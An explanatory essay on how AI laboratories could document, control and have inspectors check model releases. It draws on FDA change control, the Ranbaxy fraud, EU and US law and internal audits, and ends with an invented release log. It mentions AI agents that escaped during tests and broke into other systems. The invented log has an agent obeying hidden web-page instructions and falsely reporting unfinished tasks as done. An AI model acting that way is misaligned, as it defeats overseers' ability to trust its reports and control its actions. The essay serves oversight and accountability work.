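When an objection depends on a person raising it, a laboratory can make it harder to stay silent. Each reviewer would sign either "I object, for the reasons attached" or "I have no unresolved objection". Someone who had complained in private would then have to sign something false to keep the complaint out of the record. Keeping objectors' names from the public, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would make it easier to sign an objection. They also point to Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. Stops are ordinary on a production line, and objections to a model release would feel more ordinary too if reviewers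 filed a few for every candidate, most of them small.

Reviewers might object to everything to avoid blame later, which would make serious warnings hard to find. Asking each objector to state what evidence would settle the matter should discourage the emptiest objections. But vague unease sometimes turns out to be right, as it did before the GPT-4o update, so a reviewer who can't yet name that evidence should still be able to call for a short hold.

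People would probably still be somewhat less candid. This seems worth accepting for release decisions, because an outsider cannot use an objection made only by telephone anyway.

### FDA's plans for changing AI devices

A laboratory may rewrite a model's system prompt, retrain its safeguards, connect it to new tools or train it further, all under the same product name. Each change produces a new candidate for release. Requiring a full release decision for every change would make even minor fixes take weeks, but without any new decisions the release record would soon describe a model no longer in use.

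Manufacturers call their procedure for handling changes "change control". In a drug factory, the relevant departments and the quality unit must approve any change to a production procedure, and only authorised staff may alter master records kept on a computer. Change control is harder for makers of AI medical devices, because they want to retrain their software often and a significant change to a device usually requires a new application to the FDA.

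Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance and can then make them without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in a plan, and the agency reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

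- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether software or people will carry them out. The device must keep its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update the devices in use. It fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers.
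- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together.

If a modified device fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original catches slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 92 per cent of dangerous requests at launch, and an update passes if its refusal rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates could each pass and leave the model refusing only 82 per cent. If each update also had to stay within two points of the original, any update that took the rate below 90 per cent would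 fail.

A change that falls outside the plan or departs from the protocol will probably need a new application. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model does both, the manufacturer can install it. If the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it needs a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

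Departing from one of these plans generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, covering 2023 to 2025, found that most makers of AI devices had no such plan, as RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reported. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

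The plans also suit narrow products best. A manufacturer can list useful changes to an alarm much more easily than to a chatbot. The FDA (2026) was still asking in August how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

### A change plan for a released model

A laboratory could attach a change plan to each release decision, and the people who approve the release would also approve the plan. Changes within the plan would need only the tests it specifies and a second person's approval. Any other change would go back to the original approvers.

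| What changes | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new release decision |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Clearer wording or a different tone, if a fixed set of tests shows no loss of safety | New instructions on what to refuse, or on how to answer contested political questions |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests and stays within the limit for harmful ones | Removing or loosening a safeguard on which the release depended |
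| Tools | A new version of an existing tool with the same permissions | A tool that lets the model act in a new way, such as making payments |
| Further training | Training for a purpose listed in the plan, if every dangerous-capability score stays below its limit | Any significant new ability, or a score above the limit |

The last row should be stricter than its medical counterpart. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer wanted to advertise what its software had learned. A chatbot that has become better at finding security flaws is more dangerous whether or not the laboratory advertises the improvement, so the improvement itself should trigger a new decision.

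Testers can find an unexpected ability only if they look beyond the tests for the intended change, so an update meant to improve spreadsheet work should still go through a short set of cyberattack and biology tests. To stop many small updates from adding up to a large change without a full review, the plan could expire after, say, six months or twenty updates, whichever came first. The laboratory would then run the full set of tests on the current version and make a new decision.

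The FDA reads a device maker's plan for changes before authorising it and can reject it if it is too loose. A laboratory that writes and approves its own plan has no such outside review, and could describe the permitted changes so broadly that no update would ever fall outside them. An inspector could check for this by counting how many updates in the past year went back to the approvers.

### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

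A change procedure is only useful if staff can't bypass it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said the change broke company policy and that the code review it required for prompt changes "was circumvented". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprinted much of the statement.

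The statement is half complete as a deviation record. It covers when the change happened, which control failed and what xAI would do next. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had also reversed the change. But the statement does not identify the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. Without knowing how the review failed, an outsider can't judge whether the remedy would work.

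Something similar had happened three months earlier, in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone and had not yet absorbed the company's culture. That explanation has the same flaw as "retrain the operator". The employee's attitude may have been the immediate cause, but the system had also allowed one person to change the prompt.

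In May xAI promised two better remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction if the published prompt is the one in use. Attaching a hash from the live system to each published version would help an inspector confirm that. The checks are stronger if xAI built them into the software, so that the system would not load a prompt without a second person's approval. A written rule would change little, since the company already had one.

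In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, a congressional task force asked xAI in a letter, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" The letter also asked whether the May update had followed a different process from the usual one (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). With a log of prompt changes that named the author and approver of each, xAI could have answered the second question quickly.

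The Grok change was a bypass, which is worse for accountability than an override. Someone who overrides a criterion signs for it and gives reasons, but after a bypass, investigators have to work out who acted and why from whatever the computers logged.

### Emergency changes and how they become routine

Sometimes a laboratory has to change a released model before anyone can review the change. If users discover on a Saturday night that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, the engineer on duty should be able to block those answers at once. A good procedure allows such changes and requires those responsible to account for them afterwards.

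The simplest safeguard is to use the emergency route only for changes that restrict a model. An engineer could restore the previous version, tighten a filter or switch off a tool, while adding an ability or loosening a filter would always need ordinary approval. A second engineer should confirm each emergency change, which takes a few minutes even at night. The system would log the change automatically and reverse it after, for example, three working days unless the usual reviewers had approved it. If reversing it would bring back the danger, the system should alert a named executive instead.

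Even a restrictive change can do harm. A hastily written filter that blocks all discussion of poisons will also block questions from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Reviewers should therefore later run the tests that the engineer skipped and decide whether to keep, improve or remove the change.

An emergency route is faster than the ordinary one, so people will be tempted to use it for work that is merely late. Several signs in the log would suggest that this has happened:

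- The share of changes that staff label as emergencies rises from one quarter to the next.
- Many of them fall just before launches or other deadlines, when incidents have no particular reason to cluster.
- The stated reason is often something staff had known about for weeks.
- Temporary changes are still in place months later, after repeated extensions.
- The later review takes place long after the deadline, or never rejects anything.

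The last sign can be put into numbers. If ordinary reviewers send back one change in ten, they should send back emergency changes at least as often, since people write those in a hurry. At a rate of one in ten, the chance that 40 emergency changes in a row would all deserve approval is about 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰), so a reviewer who has approved all 40 is probably not checking them carefully.

A laboratory that finds these signs should check whether its ordinary review is too slow before it disciplines anyone. If a two-line correction to a prompt takes nine days to approve, engineers will keep labelling routine changes as emergencies.

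## Who inspects the record and what they can do

An outsider can find out that a laboratory is misusing its emergency route only by reading the change log. Makers of drugs and medical devices have to show such records to government inspectors, who can copy them, publish what they find and stop sales. These powers are much of the reason manufacturers keep honest records, when they do. AI laboratories answer to outside authorities with weaker powers, and some of their release decisions have no outside oversight.

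### From an FDA inspection to a prosecution

An FDA investigator may enter a drug plant at any reasonable time, look round and copy the records that the rules require. Inside the United States, the agency normally gives no warning. A company gains little by refusing, because the law treats its drugs as adulterated if it delays, limits or denies an inspection. If the investigator finds problems, the agency can take increasingly severe steps:

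1. The investigator gives the managers a list of apparent violations, called a Form 483. The company normally has 15 working days to reply before the FDA decides what to do next.
2. If the violations are serious, the FDA sends a warning letter and publishes it, so customers and investors can read it. The agency can also withhold approval of new products from the plant.
3. For a foreign plant, the FDA can issue an import alert. Border officials don't have to test the products before detaining them, and the alert lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.
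4. To stop a plant inside the country, the government usually has to ask a court to order a seizure or an injunction. Many companies settle by accepting a consent decree, a court order that sets conditions for continuing or resuming production.
5. Prosecutors can charge the company with selling adulterated drugs or lying to the government, and can charge its senior managers under the Park doctrine.

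These steps deter falsification only if inspectors are likely to find it. In *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for *Fortune* magazine, Eban (2013) reported that regulators inspected 40 per cent of American drug plants in 2009 but only 11 per cent of foreign ones. Inspections abroad could last less than a week, and companies received weeks of notice, while inspections of American plants were unannounced and could last up to six weeks. Advance notice gives a company time to make its false records agree with one another.

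### How Ranbaxy's false records survived an inspection

Ranbaxy, an Indian company, became one of the largest suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. In August 2004, its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked one of its engineers, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators. A few months later, Kumar told a committee of the board that the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries were partly fabricated. He asked for authority to correct the problem, got no answer and resigned within two days.

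In December 2004, a few weeks after that meeting, FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong. Thakur's team had heard that staff once forged and backdated a written procedure to deceive an inspector, then left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

Thakur left the company in April 2005 and wrote to regulators under a false name that August. His first message had too little detail to get a reply, but an appeal to the head of the FDA led to a telephone call with its investigators. When inspectors returned to Paonta Sahib in February 2006, they knew where to look this time, according to Eban. They found a company procedure that allowed staff to discard raw data. They also found climate-controlled chambers full of drug samples, with no logbook to identify them or show when staff had put them in. The FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months'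 notice of this inspection too, so the inspectors probably found these problems because of Thakur's information.

The penalties came slowly. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter in June 2006, an import alert in September 2008, a consent decree in January 2012 and a guilty plea in May 2013. The import ban came three years after Thakur first wrote, and the guilty plea came almost eight years after. Ranbaxy admitted seven felonies, including false statements to the government, and agreed to pay $500 million, but prosecutors charged none of its executives.

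The consent decree required Ranbaxy to create an office of data reliability and hire an outside auditor, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Even so, the FDA stopped two more of the company's Indian plants from supplying the American market, one in September 2013 and the other in January 2014.

An inspector who receives only a tidy release record from an AI laboratory is in much the same position as the inspectors of December 2004. To do better, the inspector needs evidence that the people who wrote the record did not control. They could rerun a test on the archived weights, compare the list of runs with the processor records, and interview reviewers without their managers present. They should also wait until the day they arrive to choose which release to examine.

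### When a regulator cannot do without the product

Even a regulator with proof of violations may hesitate to stop sales. ProPublica found that over about twelve years the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or their ingredients from import bans on more than 20 foreign factories, because it feared shortages. The FDA required extra quality checks before shipment, but did not routinely test the drugs itself and kept the exemptions largely hidden from the public and Congress. ProPublica later reported that inspectors returned to one exempted factory eleven years after a first alarming inspection and found almost identical failings.

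A frontier model could become just as hard to withdraw once hospitals, banks and government offices depend on it. But a laboratory usually still has the previous model, so a regulator could often take the milder step of ordering the laboratory to return customers to that model while it corrects the new one. To keep this option open, a laboratory should record in each release decision how long it will keep the previous model ready for use.

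### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how they can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

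The Code comes closer than any American law to requiring a release record. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views influenced the decision. The signatory must keep its documentation for at least ten years after launch and keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. But it may store the material on those decisions in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. If staff compile the file years later, they can polish it more easily than if they had sealed it with a hash on the day of the decision.

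The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, divides this responsibility into overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting the work and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company could assign all these roles to job titles and committees without naming individuals, so an investigator might still have to ask who approved a particular release.

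Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Without such fines, a company might do better to hide a damaging file than to hand it over. But the Act's powers over general-purpose models centre on written requests and access to the model, and include nothing like the FDA's unannounced visits.

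The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

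*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life cycle starts with its main training run and risk assessment must continue throughout. If the exemption applies, the AI Office might be able to examine the record of a general release but not that of the earlier decision to use the model internally.

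### What American law requires

The main American duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these laws with the European rules.

| Law | Records that must exist | Who may see them | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, a Model Report with the reasons for going ahead, and key decisions about risk | The AI Office. The public may get summaries. | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
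| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report at each launch, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public sees the framework and launch reports. The state's emergency office receives the rest. | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework. The state receives the incident reports. | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

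SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer can be liable for breaking its framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

Under this approach, the state can enforce whatever a company promised. A laboratory whose framework commits it to recording the name of every approver would break the law by leaving one out, but a laboratory that promised only "appropriate review" could keep almost no record of who decided. If the attorney general suspected a breach, the state would first have to obtain the internal file through an investigation or a lawsuit.

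The state fines are also small for a large laboratory. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of sales would cost it $1.2 billion. The state laws probably deter more through bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits than through fines.

With SB 315, signed in July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could check whether a developer's internal decisions match its published framework, provided the auditors can read the approvals, objections and logs as well as the final reports.

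At the federal level, laboratories voluntarily submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body with a budget of about $15 million. Yet the government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide on 12 June 2026 through an export control directive, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed. A regulator's decision to stop or resume a release needs a record for the same reasons a laboratory's decision does.

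### Internal auditors who report to the board

A laboratory can have its records inspected without waiting for legislation. Listed companies and banks commonly have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to AI laboratories and connects it with the Code of Practice, which requires someone to assess how a company manages severe risks and report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

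Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, the surrounding technical systems, and governance. A model audit might check whether a filter blocks questions about weapons. It gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the filter. A governance audit covers approvals, escalation and overrides. It costs less, delays launches less and stays valid for longer, because these procedures seldom change.

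Only the governance audit would test a release record. An auditor could follow one release from the signed candidate to the launch, checking that the approvals came before it, the objections were answered, and any temporary override ended on time. With a dozen releases a year, the auditor could check them all, and a random sample would be enough for smaller changes. If 20 of 400 prompt changes had skipped review, a sample of 60 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20.

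Deciding when to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit might come too late to stop any of the three launches it examines. They discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits as alternatives, but these interrupt staff more often. A laboratory could combine an annual audit of the whole procedure with an automatic check of each release for missing approvals and expired overrides.

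The paper also considers who should do the auditing. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but their independence is easier to doubt than an outside firm's. A mixed team might have an internal chief auditor who sees everything and outside specialists who examine selected files in a secure room. The paper does not test its design choices in a working laboratory. It warns that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a company still run by its founders. Giving the board control of the chief auditor's pay and dismissal, as for evaluators, would help only as far as the board is willing to challenge the chief executive.

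### Who chooses and pays the outside reviewers

When a Risk Report undergoes outside review, Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, reputation and success. They receive the report with almost no redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning, the key claims they dispute and whether the company was right to withhold material from the public. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company, including its handling of the review.

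Under the policy, reviewers get the Risk Report and some time for follow-up questions, but no right to search the logs or interview staff. These terms are good for judging an argument but less suited to finding what it left out. If a team had omitted a failed run from the report, a reviewer would have to guess that it existed before asking about it.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. By design, the reviewer does not assess whether the outcomes were right. The reviewer could find that evaluations were late, as one round was in 2024, or that the executives never sent a report to the board. But if the executives approved weak evidence on time and in the correct order, the reviewer could still find full compliance.

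The policy does not require the trust to approve this annual reviewer, and it does not specify who pays for either kind of review, though a company that commissions a review would normally pay for it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have a similar weakness, because laboratories would pay the licensed private organisations that verify their safety claims. Sexton warns that this could turn the verifiers into rubber stamps. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton also points out that the bill requires nobody to decide before launch whether to block a model.

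An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this concern is justified (Esther Duflo and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety argument.

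Illinois or Congress could copy most of the arrangement. Laboratories would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their checks. Few organisations can currently evaluate frontier models, and many of those work with the laboratories, so independent auditors for the technical questions would be hard to find. Ordinary auditing firms could audit approvals and overrides, which requires less specialised knowledge.

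### Whether inspection makes people write less

The most serious objection to opening these records is that people will write them for the inspector. Device makers raised it when the FDA proposed to end a long-standing exception from inspection for internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Several companies said they needed the exception to keep these reports complete and useful. The agency replied in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that regulators elsewhere could already see such reports, and that its own investigators could already see much of the underlying data, such as complaints. The first point is relevant to candour because companies that sell abroad already wrote for outside readers, but the agency offered no evidence on whether this had made their reports less complete or useful.

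In May 2026, three months after the rule took effect, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on a conference panel about the rule's early effects. By then the FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the rule. An agency official said investigators needed a reason to open these files. A lawyer at Johnson & Johnson said the company was training staff about the change and being "more careful" with the language of internal audits, so that they presented the context accurately. Another lawyer said nobody had yet raised the problem with him.

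More careful wording improves an audit report if the auditor replaces "complaint handling is a disaster" with "staff did not investigate 12 of 40 complaints", but makes it useless if the auditor writes "opportunities exist to strengthen complaint handling". The FDA can also read reports from before the rule took effect, so it could compare a company's older and newer reports. If the newer ones contained fewer specific findings while complaints and defects stayed the same, the companies' warning would look justified.

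Under a policy guide reissued by the FDA (2007), investigators on routine visits generally do not read the results of a company's own quality audits, though they can ask for confirmation that the audits took place. The policy is meant to encourage candid audits. A similar rule for AI laboratories would keep the internal auditor's working criticism private but let inspectors read the release record. Inspectors could also read any objections to the release, because those are part of the evidence for the decision.

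Lawsuits may worry a laboratory more than inspectors do. In an American court, people who claim that a model harmed them can demand relevant internal documents. An override entry showing that a reviewer predicted the harm would help their case considerably, so the laboratory's lawyers may prefer that reviewers not record such predictions.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that good documentation reduces liability for responsible developers by letting them prove they took reasonable care. They also argue that a laboratory cannot protect itself just by matching its competitors. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. A court might similarly find that a careful laboratory would have kept a record of known dangers.

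This argument is convincing for a laboratory that responded sensibly to its reviewers' warnings, but not for one that ignored them, because the record would make that laboratory easier to sue. That is also a reason for everyone else to want the record. The comparison with other industries also doesn't show how courts will treat AI, so a cautious lawyer might still advise writing less.

### Privilege, confidential access and insiders

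One proposed remedy is legal privilege, which keeps certain documents out of court. American hospitals have a limited form of it under a 2005 federal law. Staff can send their analysis of a medical error to a specialised safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally cannot use it but can still obtain the original medical record. A legislature could protect a laboratory's later study of an incident in the same way, while leaving the test results, objections and approvals available as evidence.

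A broader privilege would be easy to abuse. Ranbaxy hired a consulting firm, Parexel, to audit it and then claimed that the audits were confidential. The FDA asked for them in November 2006, and in July 2008 prosecutors were still asking a court to make the company hand them over. A laboratory could similarly withhold objections by sending them all through its legal department, so no new privilege should apply against the regulator.

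Giving a regulator confidential access, like that of the supervisor Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would protect candour with fewer drawbacks. California already exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law, which lowers the chance that a frank report reaches the press. But the public then depends on the regulator, which may be short of staff or have its own reasons for silence, as the FDA did over its import exemptions. If the regulator published how many records it examined, how many problems it found and what it did about them, that would reveal some of these weaknesses without identifying any reviewer.

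A regulator often needs an insider to expose a false record, since privilege and confidential access don't help with that. Insiders take large risks. After Kumar resigned, Ranbaxy's internal auditors spent ten weeks in Thakur's department. The company then accused Thakur of viewing pornography at work. Thakur denied it and said the computer records had been tampered with. Thakur later hired guards for the family home. Years later, Thakur received more than $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

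The protections for AI staff are narrower. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, which could leave out an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a deleted test. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic has voluntarily promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. None of these offers a reward like Thakur's, so an employee with valuable shares may have a lot to lose by speaking up.

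A detailed release log would at least make such a person easier to believe. Thakur's first message failed because it gave regulators too little to act on. If an employee can tell an inspector that the ninth run of a particular cyberattack test is missing from the log, and which machines it ran on, the inspector can check that the same day.

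## A complete release record worked through, with its cost

A laboratory that documents every release thoroughly can put more work into the file than into checking the model. Drug and device makers had this problem with their computer systems after 1997, and the FDA has since told them twice that they could do less.

### How Part 11 became so expensive

The FDA expected Part 11 to require little work. Two months before the rule took effect in August 1997, its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (1997) estimated 40 hours per company for each of four sections, or 8,000 hours across 50 companies. The agency also expected electronic records to reduce paperwork overall.

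Companies' estimates were far higher. Martin's *Part 11 Moves the Focus of Regulatory Compliance Beyond the Manufacturing Operation* reports an AMR Research survey in which manufacturers expected to spend between $100 million and $250 million each. At $100 an hour, even the lower figure would pay for a million hours of work. The estimates cover different things because the FDA assumed no capital costs, while the companies had to repair or replace old computer systems. Martin adds that executives suspected consultants and software vendors of exaggerating the problem to increase their revenue.

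Part of the cost came from reading Part 11 very broadly. Pharma Manufacturing's *The Paperless Chase* (2003) describes a system that sends updated forms to a client several thousand times a day. Under some readings, the rule did not allow automatic logins, so a person would have had to log in for every update. Solvay Pharmaceuticals, which thought it was ahead of most of the industry, did not expect to comply fully before 2010.

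In August 2003, the FDA decided to apply Part 11 to fewer records. It accepted in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that some broad readings of the rule could add unnecessary costs and discourage new technology without benefiting public health. Under the narrower approach, the rule generally did not apply if, for example, a company printed a record and worked from the paper.

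The agency also stopped enforcing Part 11's own requirements on audit trails, record retention, copying and validation (producing evidence that a computer system does its job). It largely exempted systems already running before the rule took effect. It continued to enforce the requirements on access, signatures and personal accountability, and companies still had to obey the predicate rules. For everything else, the FDA advised companies to base their decisions on a written risk assessment. It noted that validation would not matter for a word processor used only to write procedures.

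The FDA relaxed several technical controls, including audit trails, and kept the ones that connect an action to a person. It still asked for audit trails under the GMP rules in its 2018 guidance on data integrity.

In September 2004, the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), which represented 13 trade associations, petitioned the FDA to revoke the rule. It argued that Part 11 duplicated the predicate rules and made companies keep obsolete systems just to satisfy its inspection and retention requirements. The FDA kept the rule. In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2024), it estimates the burden at 60 hours a year for each of 5,000 companies.

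### Fitting the evidence to the risk

Many companies kept documenting nearly everything. KPMG's *Shifting from compliance to quality* (2022) surveyed 163 people at drug and device companies, and 38 per cent said validation took at least a quarter of their project spending. About half gave a lower share, which fits poorly with the claim in KPMG's summary that 40 to 50 per cent or more is typical. KPMG sells advice on switching to newer methods, so it has an interest in making the old ones look wasteful. But it plausibly attributes the heavy documentation to inspectors who remained conservative and companies that wrote whatever they thought would get them through an inspection.

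In September 2025, the FDA issued guidance on a lighter approach called computer software assurance. It replaced that guidance in February 2026 with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The nonbinding guidance covers software that companies use to make devices or run their quality systems, not the software inside a device. Its main principle is that validation should be no more burdensome than the risk requires.

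A manufacturer first writes down what each software function is for, then considers what would happen if it failed. If a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, the function is a "high process risk" and needs more rigorous testing, often from a step-by-step script. For other functions, an experienced tester might just try to break the software. The FDA gives the example of a program that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the program does the checking too.

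The guidance includes a sample record for a spreadsheet that graphs product defects. The record is about half a page long and covers the spreadsheet's purpose, the risk, the version, each test, the conclusion, and the tester's name and date. One test failed because someone typed text into a field meant for numbers. The manufacturer changed the field to accept only numbers and repeated the test. The record includes both results. The FDA also recommends relying on logs that software already keeps instead of adding screenshots and paper copies.

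An AI laboratory could treat its evaluations the same way, with detailed plans for the few on which a release depends and automatic logs for the rest. But in another of the FDA's examples, an electronic signature function is not a high process risk, because its failure would not endanger a patient. By that reasoning, a laboratory would take the least care over its record of who approved a model, so when deciding how much care an entry needs, it should also consider whether an outsider would need that entry to establish what people knew and decided.

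### An invented release

The laboratory, people and numbers in this example are invented. The laboratory wants to release an office agent that reads web pages, moves files and completes tasks on customers' computers. It plans 40 evaluations, each a single run of several hundred questions or tasks, and the release depends on 12 of them. The process takes 12 days.

| Time | Author | Entry and its meaning | Linked evidence |
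|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:40 | Arun Mehta, training team | Proposes candidate A for general release | Hash of the weights, system prompt, safeguards and tools |
| Day 1, 16:15 | Nina Okafor, head of evaluation | Signature 1: approves the 40 evaluations and their limits | Test plan, with a list of results its writers had already seen |
| Day 3, 11:02 | Testing software | Evaluation 12 fails: the agent refused 252 of 300 weapons questions (84 per cent, minimum 94) | All answers and grades |
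| Day 3, 15:30 | Luis Brandt, test lead | Gives the cause: the grading model timed out on 36 answers, and the software counted them as failures. Orders one re-run | Server log showing 36 timeouts |
| Day 4, 02:10 | Testing software | Evaluation 12 passes: 287 of 300 refused (96 per cent) | Both sets of answers |
| Day 5, 08:47 | Testing software | Evaluation 23 fails: the agent obeyed hidden instructions on 9 of 200 web pages (maximum 4) | The agent's actions on each page |
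| Day 8, 10:20 | Arun Mehta | Replaces A with candidate B, which asks the customer before sending files outside the company | New hash, and reasons for keeping 22 results from A |
| Day 9, 18:05 | Testing software | Evaluation 23 passes: 2 of 200 new pages | The agent's actions on each page |
| Day 9, 21:30 | Testing software | Evaluation 31 fails: the agent reported 21 of 300 tasks as finished when they were not (maximum 15) | Task files and the agent's reports |
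| Day 10, 09:15 | Luis Brandt | Signature 2: states that the list of 54 runs is complete | Processor records |
| Day 10, 16:40 | Mei Lindqvist, safety reviewer | Signature 3: has read the 12 most important results and objects to the release | Written objection |
| Day 11, 11:30 | Helen Strand, chief executive | Answers the objection and sets conditions | Time limit and plan for a second test |
| Day 12, 10:05 | Nina Okafor | Signature 4: approves the release under those conditions | Hash of the complete file |
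| Day 12, 15:20 | Helen Strand | Signature 5: overrides evaluation 31 and the objection, and authorises general release | Hash of the complete file |
| Day 12, 17:00 | Deployment system | Puts candidate B on sale | Hash matching the approved one |

The laboratory also deposits a hash of the log with an outside auditor after the first signature, at the end of testing, and after the last signature.

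An investigator can check Brandt's explanation of the first failure. If the agent had refused all 36 questions whose answers went ungraded, the original score would have been 288, almost the same as the re-run score of 287. A re-run score of 299 would have been suspicious, because the timeouts could not account for such a large improvement.

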